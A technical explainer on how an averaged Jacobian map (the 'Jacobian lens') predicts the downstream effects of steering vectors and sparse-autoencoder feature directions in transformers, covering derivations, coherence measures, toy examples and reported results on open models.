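# Predicting how steering vectors and feature directions reach later layers with one averaged linear map

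## Steering vectors, feature directions and the averaged map

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next token. Researchers who study or control these networks often work with single vectors at an intermediate layer. They may add a vector to the network's internal state to change how the model behaves, or look for directions that correspond to recognisable features of the text, such as its language or topic. Later layers transform these vectors nonlinearly and differently for each prompt. In 2026 interpretability researchers began to approximate this transformation with one fixed matrix, the network's local derivative averaged over many texts. They built the matrix to read a model's intermediate states. Whether it also predicts what an added vector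 will do, or which feature at a later layer continues a feature at an earlier one, is a separate question.

### The residual stream and two kinds of vector

At each token position a transformer holds a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. With $h_\ell$ for the vector at layer $\ell$, one layer does this:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The function $f_\ell$ contains attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, the vector has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The results are the token scores, or logits.

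Activation addition changes the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v$$

Here $t$ is the token position, $\alpha$ the strength, and $v$ the fixed steering vector. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gives a typical recipe for honesty. The experimenters recorded the residual stream at the last token under an honest persona and under an untruthful one, took the difference of the two means, and added it at all token positions at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At strength 1.0 the added vector was as long as the median residual-stream vector at that layer. Above 1.0 the model often produced incoherent text. In practice, then, a steering vector can be as long as the residual-stream vector it is added to, which is a problem for any prediction based on a derivative, because derivatives describe the effect of small changes.

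Feature directions come from a different procedure. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. In its simplest form it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^\top h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i z_i(h)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training moves the reconstruction $\hat h$ towards $h$ while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero on any one token. Each learned unit, or latent, has two vectors, which can point in different directions. The encoder vector $e_i$ and the threshold set by $b_i$ determine when the latent is active. The feature direction is the decoder vector $d_i$, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to $z_i$.

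Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so latent 512 at layer 10 has no special relation to latent 512 at layer 20. To follow a feature across layers, they have to match latents after training. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) point out that earlier training methods never directly reward a layer's latents for predicting those of the following layer, and they introduce a method that does. Matching can be difficult even at a single layer, since *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites work showing that identically trained SAEs learn different features, and that one feature can split into several in another SAE.

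### From one prompt's derivative to an average

Take one prompt $x$ and hold everything about it fixed except the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The state at a later layer $m$ and position $t'$ is then a function of that one vector, and its matrix of derivatives is the local Jacobian:

$$J_x = \frac{\partial h_{m,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the later state changes as coordinate $j$ of the earlier state changes. For a small push $\delta$,

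$$h_{m,t'}(h_{\ell,t} + \delta) \approx h_{m,t'}(h_{\ell,t}) + J_x\,\delta$$

and $J_x\delta$ is the first-order prediction for this prompt. It becomes exact only as the push shrinks to zero. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, add that its usable radius is smaller where the function is more curved.

Each layer adds to the stream, so the Jacobian between neighbouring layers at a single position is the identity matrix plus the derivative of $f_\ell$, as *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) sets out. A vector added to the stream therefore reaches the next layer as itself plus the change it causes in the output of $f_\ell$. Over dozens of layers, these changes compound and spread to other positions.

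Some methods analyze one prompt at a time. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), for instance, uses the derivative of the output with respect to each input token to measure that token's influence on a prediction. These methods need a new matrix for every new prompt, so they can't predict in advance what a vector will do.

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, had a further reason to average. On their account a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to voice a concept with the particular use it has for that concept in that context, and averaging isolates the first. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, rests on the matrix

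$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\,J_x^{(t \to t')}\,\big], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $J_x^{(t \to t')}$ is the local Jacobian on prompt $x$ from position $t$ at layer $\ell$ to position $t'$ at the final layer, and the mean is over prompts and both positions. The condition $t' \ge t$ is there because a token in these models can influence only its own position and later ones. The average runs over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles the model's training data, and yields one square matrix per layer. To read an intermediate state, one multiplies by this matrix in place of running the remaining layers, and then applies the usual last steps:

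$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens that the state disposes the model to produce, now or later. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main subject, the researchers in fact stopped at the second-to-last layer, since the last one sometimes added noise to the readings.)

The program computes the Jacobian one row at a time. For coordinate $i$ of the final state, it sets a gradient of 1 in that coordinate at every position and runs one backward pass, the same operation used in training. The resulting gradient at each earlier position is row $i$ of that position's Jacobian, summed over the later positions it affects. One backward pass gives this row for every layer, but each prompt needs one pass per coordinate of the residual stream. The program then averages the results over positions and prompts.

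The estimate of the averaged map stabilizes after relatively few prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat two older readout methods at recovering intermediate concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) used 256 passages for most of its models, and lenses estimated from separate halves of the text agreed at rank correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 across 14 models. So if the averaged map gives a wrong prediction on some prompt, too small a sample is unlikely to be the cause.

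Nothing in the definition requires the target to be the final layer. For any earlier layer $\ell$ and later layer $m$ there is an averaged map

$$\bar J_{\ell \to m} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{m,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) compute maps of this kind to intermediate layers, including layer 24 of the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B. Each pair of layers needs its own average. Multiplying the averaged maps for layers 10 to 15 and 15 to 20 does not in general give the averaged map for 10 to 20, because the mean of a product is not generally the product of the means.

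Another way to obtain a single matrix is to regress later states on earlier ones by least squares. Yan and colleagues prove that this matrix agrees with the averaged Jacobian when the activations are Gaussian. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, argues that regression also captures whatever the model tends to compute alongside a concept.

### Sums, averages and the positions they cover

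Published versions of the map differ in how they treat the later positions. Murphy and Brostow sum the Jacobians over all $t' \ge t$ and average only over source positions and texts. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) does the same and applies the lens to Mamba, a non-transformer architecture. The equation in Gurnee and colleagues averages over $t'$, but their pseudocode sums over it.

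If every pair of positions counts equally, choosing between summing and averaging only rescales the matrix. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs with $t' \ge t$, or 64.5 per source position, so the summed matrix is 64.5 times the averaged one. Both predict the same directions, but the predicted sizes differ by that factor. (Averaging within each source position first would give more weight to late source positions and could change the directions slightly.) The factor doesn't affect reading tokens, because the normalisation step removes it. It does matter for predicting the size of an effect, and the right version depends on the experiment. If an experimenter adds $\delta$ at every position, each position in the later layer is affected by the additions at its own position and all earlier ones, so the average shift per position is, to first order, the summed matrix times $\delta$. The averaged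 matrix gives the mean effect at one position of adding $\delta$ at one position.

Leaving out the case $t' = t$ is a more serious change. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) averages only over strictly later positions. The direct path, along which a vector stays in the residual stream, exists only at the vector's own position, and attention has to carry everything that reaches another token. The resulting matrix therefore describes a vector's effect on later tokens and omits its effect at its own position. The same-position part is arguably the one to use for following a feature from layer to layer at one token.

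### Pushing a direction forward and pulling a readout back

There are two ways to multiply by the averaged map, and people often confuse them.

Let $d$ be a direction at layer $\ell$, such as a steering vector or an SAE decoder vector. The averaged map $\bar J$ sends it to the transported direction $\bar J d$, which is the average first-order change at the later layer per unit of $d$ added at layer $\ell$.

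The other starts at the output. Let $u$ be the readout vector of a token, its row of $W_U$. (Murphy and Brostow also fold the learned scaling of the final normalisation into $u$.) The product $\bar J^\top u$ is the token's J-lens vector, the direction at layer $\ell$ that, on average and to first order, most raises the token's score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes both uses of this vector. Its inner product with the current state measures how strongly that state promotes the token, and it can also serve as a steering vector. Gurnee and colleagues use J-lens vectors in both ways, and report that injecting one changes which concept the model claims to have in mind.

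The two operations meet in a single number, the predicted change in the token's score:

$$u^\top(\bar J d) = (\bar J^\top u)^\top d$$

They are not inverses, though. A toy case with two coordinates makes this plain. Let

$$\bar J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens vector is $\bar J^\top u = (1, 2)$. Applying $\bar J$ to it gives $(5, 2)$, which does not point along $u$. $\bar J$ maps $(1, 0)$ exactly to $u$, but at unit length this direction adds only 1 to the token's score, while the J-lens vector adds about 2.24. The J-lens vector adds more because it also uses the second input coordinate, which moves the second output coordinate as a side effect. In general, the best direction for promoting a token therefore differs from the one that $\bar J$ maps to the token's readout.

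Murphy and Brostow give another reason to distinguish the two kinds of vector. Suppose we change the coordinates at layer $\ell$ by an invertible matrix $M$, and the next layers undo the change, so that the model computes the same function. An activation direction $d$ becomes $Md$, and a J-lens vector $v$ becomes $M^{-\top}v$. This preserves the inner product of $d$ and $v$, but it can change the angle between two decoder vectors or between two J-lens vectors. They also argue that the normalisation steps in real transformers rule out nearly every such $M$ except rotations, so angles within one model are still meaningful.

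The logit lens, an older method, is the special case in which the matrix is the identity. It applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate state, as though all layers shared one coordinate system. The identity leaves directions unchanged, so a J-lens vector becomes the token's readout vector. The assumption of shared coordinates is reasonable near the final layers. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, the J-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token were nearly orthogonal in roughly the first third of the network. Their cosine similarity rose to about 0.7 just past the midpoint and approached 1 in the final few layers. The identity is therefore the baseline for judging the averaged map, and a good prediction over the last few layers is weak evidence for the map because the identity would have predicted almost as well.

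### What would count as success

For steering vectors, the question is whether the averaged map predicts what the vector does on a given prompt. Let $\Delta_x$ be the measured change at the later layer when an experimenter adds $\alpha v$ on prompt $x$. For one source position and one target position it splits into

$$\Delta_x = \alpha \bar J v \;+\; \alpha (J_x - \bar J)\, v \;+\; r_x(\alpha v)$$

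The first term is the prediction, the second is the error from using an average Jacobian in place of this prompt's own, and the third is the error from curvature. As $\alpha$ decreases, the curvature error shrinks faster than the effect itself, while the averaging error stays the same fraction of the effect. If the prediction is still poor at small $\alpha$, the averaging error is the cause.

The second term averages to zero over prompts from the same distribution, by definition. Murphy and Brostow rely on this when they call the J-lens vector the exact steepest direction for the expected first-order effect, even where the Jacobians of single prompts vary. Ostrow and colleagues object that an average Jacobian "has no reason to behave like any of its elements". Both are right, because Murphy and Brostow describe the mean over many prompts, while Ostrow and colleagues are concerned with individual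 prompts, which are usually what interests a person steering a model.

Success can then be measured in several ways. The weakest useful test checks only direction, and requires a high cosine between $\bar J v$ and $\Delta_x$. A stricter test also requires their lengths to agree, and this is the test that a wrong convention about positions would spoil. A third test compares side effects on the output. In Murphy and Brostow's example, a push towards *dog* should raise *puppy* more than *carburetor*. They predict the whole profile of side effects from inner products of J-lens vectors and compare its ranking with the measured shifts in log-probability. They first subtract row and column averages from those shifts, because raising one token's probability lowers all the others together. A correct ranking may be enough for choosing between two steering vectors, but not for setting a strength, because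 every predicted size could still be wrong.

Tests on the whole vector can also understate what the map preserves. Wang and Reid used an averaged map to carry a state across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, and the result had a cosine of only 0.19 with the actual state at the target layer. The concept *Italy*, which the prompt implied but never named, was still recoverable from the result.

For feature directions, the test is whether the map takes a feature's decoder vector to that of the same feature at the later layer. The obvious procedure is to compute $\bar J_{\ell\to m} d_i$, take its cosine with every decoder vector of the later SAE, and pick the highest. The cosine ignores the size of the transported vector. The baseline is again the identity, which means comparing the two decoder vectors directly. Scoring the match requires evidence other than direction that the two latents represent the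 same feature, such as whether they are active on the same tokens.

A harder test is whether the right latent fires. If an experimenter adds $\alpha d_i$ at the earlier layer, the predicted rise in the input to latent $j$ at the later layer is

$$\alpha\, e_j^\top \bar J_{\ell\to m}\, d_i$$

with the encoder vector $e_j$ in place of a token's readout. The latent becomes active only if this rise carries it over its threshold, and how far it has to go depends on the prompt. A latent whose decoder matches the transported direction well can therefore stay silent, while another with a poorer match fires.

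A correct causal prediction does not guarantee that features have been matched correctly across layers. Suppose a *France* direction in the middle layers raises a *Paris* latent in a later layer because the prompts often ask for capitals. The averaged map would correctly predict the effect of the intervention, but the *Paris* latent would not be the later form of the *France* feature.

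## What averaging over contexts preserves and what it cancels

The averaging error $\alpha(J_x-\bar J)v$ cancels over many prompts, but on a single prompt it can be larger than the prediction. Its size depends on the direction $v$.

### Exact on average

Let $\delta$ be a small vector, the same for every prompt. Because the expectation is linear,

$$\mathbb{E}[J_x\delta] = \mathbb{E}[J_x]\,\delta = \bar J\delta$$

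This requires no assumption about how the Jacobians vary from prompt to prompt, only that $\delta$ is constant.

Experimenters usually add the vector at every position, and Murphy and Brostow show that the argument still holds. Summing the change in a token's readout $u$ over all final-layer positions $t'$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{t'}\sum_{t\le t'} u^\top J_x^{(t\to t')}\delta\Big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{t'\ge t} u^\top J_x^{(t\to t')}\delta\Big] = N\,u^\top J^{\text{sum}}\delta$$

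Here $N$ is the number of positions and $J^{\text{sum}}$ is the summed version of the map. Both double sums run over the same pairs of positions. The left one groups them by the position that receives the effect, the right one by the position where the addition took place. A three-token prompt has six such pairs either way. (In their steering experiment Murphy and Brostow add the vector at every position from 16 onwards, to match this sum.)

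Besides requiring small vectors and prompts like those in the average, the guarantee covers only the readout $u^\top h$ before the final normalisation. Computing the actual logit also involves dividing by a scale that differs between prompts, which Murphy and Brostow treat as fixed. The guarantee also requires a vector that is the same for every prompt, such as a fixed steering vector. It therefore doesn't cover J-lens readings, for which researchers built the map. These readings multiply $\bar J$ by the prompt's own state $h_x$, and $\mathbb{E}[J_xh_x]$ differs from $\bar J\,\mathbb{E}[h_x]$ whenever the Jacobian and the state vary together.

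### The share of the response that the average explains

To see how far single prompts stray from the average, write one context's response as $J_xv = \bar Jv + (J_x-\bar J)v$. (A context here is a prompt together with the positions involved.) Taking squared lengths and averaging over contexts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|J_xv\|^2 = \|\bar Jv\|^2 + 2\,\big\langle \bar Jv,\ \mathbb{E}[(J_x-\bar J)v]\big\rangle + \mathbb{E}\|(J_x-\bar J)v\|^2$$

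The middle term is zero, because deviations from a mean average to zero. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\|J_xv\|^2 = \|\bar Jv\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|(J_x-\bar J)v\|^2$$

which is the usual split of a mean square into a squared mean and a variance, written for vectors. The share of the response that the average explains is therefore

$$S(v) = \frac{\|\bar Jv\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|J_xv\|^2}$$

A direction with $S(v)=1$ has the same effect in every context. At $S(v)=0$ the effects cancel completely, however strong each one is.

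No fixed matrix can reduce the unexplained part below $1-S(v)$, because replacing $\bar J$ with another matrix $A$ adds $\|(\bar J-A)v\|^2$ to the mean squared error. So neither a regression matrix nor the identity can predict first-order responses better than the averaged map over the contexts used to compute the average. If the averaged map predicts poorly on those contexts, the cause is the use of one matrix for all prompts.

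Take a direction whose effect is a single number. In 75% of contexts the response is $+1$, and in the other 25% it is $-1$. The averaged map predicts $0.75 - 0.25 = +0.5$, a value that never occurs. The prediction is 0.5 too low in three contexts out of four and 1.5 too high in the fourth, so the mean squared error is

$$0.75 \times 0.5^2 + 0.25 \times 1.5^2 = 0.75$$

The mean squared response is 1, and the average response explains a 0.25 share of it. The coherence, which is the length of the average response divided by the average length of the responses, is 0.5. If the direction kept its sign in 90% of contexts, the coherence would be 0.8 and the share 0.64. At 60%, the coherence would be 0.2 and the share 0.04.

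A share of 0.25 can also arise when the map predicts some effects exactly. Suppose every response has length 1 and consists of a component of 0.5 along some fixed direction $e$, plus a perpendicular component of about 0.87 whose direction varies across contexts and averages to zero. The coherence is again 0.5 and the share 0.25. But the averaged map now predicts the effect along $e$ exactly on every prompt, including the effect on a token whose readout vector points along $e$. The whole-vector share therefore understates how well the map predicts some readouts. For a single token with readout vector $u$, the relevant share is $(u^\top\bar Jv)^2/\mathbb{E}[(u^\top J_xv)^2]$, which is 0.25 in the first example and 1 in the second.

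Wang and Reid argue that over long spans of layers, most of the response depends on the prompt and cancels in the average, while the few directions on which the prompts' Jacobians agree survive. This would explain how their averaged map could carry the concept *Italy* across 39 layers but reproduce the full state so poorly.

Contexts with large responses also have more influence on the average. If nine contexts respond with $+0.1$ and a tenth with $-2$, the mean is $-0.11$, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten contexts. Real Jacobians are similarly uneven. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in a prompt and found that a small fraction of the pairs accounts for most of the total, increasingly so at later layers. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour. The rest involve a few positions that influence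 many later ones, or that many earlier ones influence. Averaging only over the top 10% to 20% of positions by this measure made the lens better at reading out intermediate concepts. But the resulting matrix no longer gives the exact average effect over all positions, so it may not be better at predicting the effect of a steering vector.

### Measuring agreement on real models

$S(v)$ can be computed for a new direction from $\bar J$ and a second averaged matrix, without going back to the individual Jacobians. Let $M = \mathbb{E}[J_x^\top J_x]$. Then $v^\top M v = \mathbb{E}\|J_xv\|^2$, which is the denominator of $S(v)$, and $\bar J$ gives the numerator. *JLD* (2026), a method for measuring how different two images look, computes a matrix of this kind for a vision encoder, because squaring the responses before averaging stops opposite signs from cancelling. $M$ alone shows how strong a direction's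 effect is, but not which direction that effect takes in the later layer. A program that already computes every $J_x$ could accumulate both matrices in one run and then compute $S(v)$ for any steering vector or feature direction.

Researchers have more often measured agreement for the matrix as a whole. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence as $\|\bar J\|_F^2 / \mathbb{E}\|J_x\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This equals the average of $S(v)$ over any set of perpendicular directions that spans the space, weighted toward directions with large responses. The value of $S(v)$ for a particular direction can be far above or below this average.

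The whole-matrix share over a short span can be roughly estimated from Wang and Reid's measurements on Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times in succession. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, single-prompt Jacobians near the target layer had a size of about 1.3 to 1.5, and the averaged map one layer out had a size of 1.24. Squaring the ratio of the averaged size to the single-prompt size gives a share of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. For spans of more than 48 layers, the size of the averaged map fell to between 0.13 and 0.3. Wang and Reid attribute this drop to cancellation, but smaller single-prompt Jacobians could also explain it. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring both sizes over the same span.

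Mackey and colleagues also compared the two kinds of matrix by reading intermediate states with the averaged map and with each prompt's exact Jacobian. They used six sets of prompts where the concept the model should be representing is known. The table gives the rank of the correct token, taking the median within each set and then the mean of the six medians. KL divergence measures how far a lens's token probabilities are from the model's own.

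| Model | Matrix | Correct token ranked first | Rank of correct token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | averaged | 19.5% | 462 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | the prompt's own | 29.5% | 466 | 6.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | averaged | 20.4% | 251 | 7.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | the prompt's own | 28.6% | 461 | 4.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | averaged | 30.5% | 24 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | the prompt's own | 23.8% | 187 | 3.3 |

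The prompt's own Jacobian had the lower KL divergence in all three models, but the averaged map ranked the correct concept much higher in two of them and about equally in the third. Mackey and colleagues suggest that information specific to the context adds noise to the local Jacobian. On intermediate results in arithmetic, the prompt's own Jacobian did better in every model, with median ranks of 1, 1 and 3 against 35, 7 and 7 for the averaged map. On factual questions that need two steps, the averaged map did better in every model, though only slightly in LLaMA. Averaging therefore seems to remove much of what determines the output on one prompt and keep some associations that hold across prompts. These results concern only readings. For a small added vector, the prompt's own Jacobian gives the correct first-order effect by definition.

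### Magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence

A direction can have a small average effect because its individual effects are small or because they cancel. Ostrow and colleagues separate these cases, and they also separate cancellation between contexts from cancellation between token positions. Let $K_{x,\tau}$ be the Jacobian from a position at layer $\ell$ to the final-layer position $\tau$ tokens later, with $\tau$ (the lag) running from 1 to some maximum, and let $G_x$ be its average over lags within one context. For a direction $v$ of length 1 they define

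$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\|K_{x,\tau}v\|, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\|G_xv\|}{\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\|K_{x,\tau}v\|}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_xG_xv\|}{\mathbb{E}_x\|G_xv\|}$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average length of the response. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if, within each context, the response points the same way at every later token. The context coherence $\rho_c$ is 1 if the lag-averaged response points the same way in every context. In the product, each denominator cancels the numerator before it:

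$$\|\bar Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The left side is the gain of the averaged map on $v$. The map's leading singular direction, the unit vector it amplifies most, is the one with the largest product of the three factors. But a large gain doesn't guarantee reliable predictions. A direction with magnitude 4 and both coherences at 0.5 has a gain of 1, the same as a direction with magnitude 1 and perfect coherence, but the prediction on a single prompt is much worse for the first direction.

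Context coherence $\rho_c$ is a ratio of lengths, while $S(v)$ is a ratio of squared lengths. If all contexts respond with equal strength, the share of the lag-averaged response explained is exactly $\rho_c^2$, as in the 75% example. If the strengths differ, the share is smaller than $\rho_c^2$. With nine responses of $+0.1$ and one of $-2$, $\rho_c$ is 0.38 and its square is 0.14, but the share explained is only 0.03.

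Cancellation over lags does less harm than cancellation between contexts, because an experimenter knows the lag in advance. Ostrow and colleagues built a test case with hidden states that move around a ring of eight places as the text proceeds. One state jumps halfway round at every token, and its effect on the prediction reverses at each step. At any given lag the effect has the same sign in every context (context coherence 1), but averaging over lags removes most of it (lag coherence 0.24). A separate matrix for each lag would keep the effect. So would their modified lens, which multiplies the response at lag $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging and so picks out effects that oscillate at a chosen frequency $\omega$. An experimenter can correct for cancellation between contexts in a similar way only by knowing what distinguishes the contexts.

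Ostrow and colleagues also give conditions under which the average recovers structure that all contexts share. They write each Jacobian as a shared part plus a context-specific part, and assume that the context-specific part is on average no larger than the shared part. Let $\eta$, between 0 and 1, bound how much the context-specific responses of two randomly chosen contexts overlap. Averaging then shrinks the context-specific part to at most $\sqrt{\eta}$ times the size of the shared part, which is a fifth when $\eta = 0.04$. If the size assumption fails and context-specific effects are much stronger than shared ones, what remains of them after averaging could still dominate.

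### Coherence in four open models

Ostrow and colleagues measured the three factors in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, from the middle layer of each model to the last. They fitted the averaged map on 512 Wikipedia articles and took its 50 leading singular directions. They then multiplied each direction by the exact Jacobians from 80 other texts per run (news, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes), at lags of up to 128 tokens. They compared these directions with random directions, the directions of greatest variance in the activations, and directions from two methods for finding slowly changing or predictable signals.

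In every model, all three factors fell steadily from the first lens direction to the fiftieth, while the other methods' results were far less orderly. The lens directions were more coherent than random ones in every model. The directions of greatest variance had surprisingly large magnitudes, and in Qwen3-14B their magnitudes matched those of the lens directions from about the sixth onwards. Coherence declined most steeply in Qwen3-14B, so the larger model had fewer directions that act similarly across contexts.

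Some ordering is expected, because the procedure picks directions for which the product of the three factors is high. It is more informative that the ordering also held on kinds of text not used in the fitting. The result is less encouraging for steering, because a steering vector made from a difference of mean activations, or a decoder vector from an SAE, has not been selected this way, and its coherence could be anywhere between 0 and 1. There is more reason to expect high coherence from J-lens vectors, because Ostrow and colleagues show that each one is a mixture of the singular directions, weighted in proportion to their gains.

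Coherence estimates from few contexts also tend to be too high, because unrelated responses don't cancel completely in a finite sample. For 80 unrelated responses of equal length, the estimate would be about $1/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.11$, even though the true value is zero.

Ostrow and colleagues also compared the averaged map with individual Jacobians. For each of the four models, they computed 768 exact Jacobians, at eight positions in each of 96 prompts, including prompts in six languages, program code, mathematics, poetry and legal text. They compared the 100 largest singular values of each matrix, which describe how unevenly it amplifies different directions. In a two-dimensional projection of these values, the averaged matrix lay apart from the individual Jacobians. The singular vectors showed a similar separation.

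A two-by-two case shows how this can happen:

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each context amplifies one direction ten times as much as the other, but the average amplifies both equally. The averaged map is therefore not a typical Jacobian, and one can't use its spectrum to judge how sensitive the model is on a given prompt. Its predictions can still be useful for some directions, because if all 768 matrices map a direction to the same output, their average would too.

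### A task in which a key flips the meaning of a token

Nobody knows what the coherence of a direction in a language model should be, so Ostrow and colleagues designed a task where they could calculate it. The data come from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose underlying states are only partly visible. This one has three hidden states, each with two possible values. At every step, each state keeps its value with probability 0.95 and otherwise takes a random one. About one token in five reveals the states.

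Every token also displays a key for each state, either $+1$ or $-1$. If the key at the previous token was $-1$, the current token shows the opposite of the true state. A model that wants to use a token must therefore look back one step to find out what it means. The key is $+1$ with probability $(1+\psi)/2$, and the researchers gave the three states different values of $\psi$:

- With $\psi = 1$ the key never flips the token.
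- With $\psi = 0.75$ it flips the token in 12.5% of cases.
- With $\psi = 0$ it flips the token half the time.

A value of 0.5 would reproduce the earlier example, with 75% of contexts on one side and 25% on the other.

The best possible predictor for this task is a Bayes filter, which updates its probabilities for the hidden states at every token. Ostrow and colleagues derive that the filter's context coherence for each state is exactly $\psi$, while magnitude and lag coherence are the same for all three states. Simulations of the filter matched the derivation. They also trained small two-layer transformers on 500,000 sequences, with eight random seeds. As predicted, the transformers' averaged map ranked the three states in order of context coherence, though the result was noisier than in versions of the task that varied magnitude or lag coherence. Several of the map's leading directions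 corresponded to the keys, or to whether the current token revealed anything.

The size of the transformers' coherence did not match the theory. It was much higher than the filter's for the state with $\psi = 0$, where the filter's responses cancel completely, and lower for the two more coherent states. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards extracting information that doesn't depend on context.

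That may be so, but the filter outputs probabilities and the transformer outputs token scores, so the two are not quite comparable, and the researchers rely on the theory only for the order of the states. Another possible explanation for the layer after the first block is that once attention has combined a token with its key, the model can represent the true state, and a direction for that state can act the same way whatever the key was. This would not explain why coherence was also too high at the input to the first block, before any attention has run. If the explanation is right for the later layer, though, coherence depends on the layer as well as the direction, and the same concept could have unpredictable effects at one layer and predictable effects at the next.

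### Averaged maps for successive layers need not chain

For one prompt, the Jacobian across two steps is the product of the Jacobians of the steps. Call them $A_x$ for the first step and $B_x$ for the second, both at a single position to keep the example simple. For the averages there is an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}[B_xA_x] = \bar B\bar A + \mathbb{E}\big[(B_x-\bar B)(A_x-\bar A)\big]$$

The last term is zero if the two steps vary independently. Otherwise the exactness argument fails at the second step, because its input is $A_xv$, which differs between prompts, and not the fixed vector $v$ that entered the first step.

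Suppose two contexts are equally common, and each of two steps multiplies a direction by $+1$ in the first context and by $-1$ in the second. Each step averages to 0, so the chained prediction is 0. But the two steps together multiply the direction by $+1$ in both contexts, because $(-1)\times(-1) = +1$. The direct averaged map therefore gives $+1$, which is correct in both. The direction's coherence is 0 over each single step and 1 over the two steps together.

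Chaining can also predict a nonzero average effect when the true average is 0. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, and the first step flips the sign only in the third while the second step flips it only in the fourth. Each step averages 0.5, so the chained prediction is 0.25. The true effects are $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$, which average 0.

Wang and Reid measured how far real models depart from the rule by taking the cosine between the direct averaged map and the product of two averaged maps that meet at an intermediate layer. For Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, the cosine ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 when the maps met at layer 24. It was lowest for the earliest starting layers, because the correlation between the two steps grows with the span. For Ouro, the cosine was between 0.94 and 1.00 when the maps met where one pass through its layers ends and the next begins. Ouro is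 trained so that its state at these points can be read as output, which Wang and Reid believe removes most of the correlation between passes. Huginn-0125, which repeats a four-layer block without such training, gave cosines from 0.25 to 0.84, and the product underestimated the true effect in that model.

With a cosine of 0.69 between whole matrices, individual directions can still chain well or very badly. Following a feature through a transformer by multiplying averaged maps one layer at a time can therefore lose a feature that the direct map would have preserved.

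## Measured effects of steering compared with the prediction

Murphy and Brostow tested how well the averaged map predicts the effects of steering in 19 language models from five families, ranging from 410 million to 14 billion parameters. They added J-lens vectors, which come from the averaged map itself, recorded how the scores of many words changed, and compared the changes with the predicted ones. Other researchers have steered with vectors made from differences between activations but did not compare the results with the averaged map's numerical predictions.

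### Steering towards 300 words

For each of 300 words, Murphy and Brostow took the word's J-lens vector $v_s$, scaled it to unit length, and added it slightly past the middle of the model, at 53% of its depth:

$$h \leftarrow h + r\,\hat v_s$$

Here $r$ is the median length of the residual-stream vector at that layer. They steered 16 prompts they had not used to estimate the map, and scored 1,500 candidate words with and without the added vector.

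A step of this size is far from infinitesimal. If the vector is perpendicular to the state, adding it turns the state by 45 degrees. Murphy and Brostow note that normalisation in later layers rescales the stream to a fixed length, so steering changes only the direction of the input to those layers.

In 18 of the 19 models, the target word rose to first place for 92–100% of the words. In Qwen3-8B it did so for only 52%, but steering at 73% depth instead raised this to 98.7%. The poor result at mid-depth could come from Jacobians that differ between prompts or from curvature, if the step was too large. Repeating the test with a much shorter vector would help distinguish these, because only the curvature error shrinks relative to the effect.

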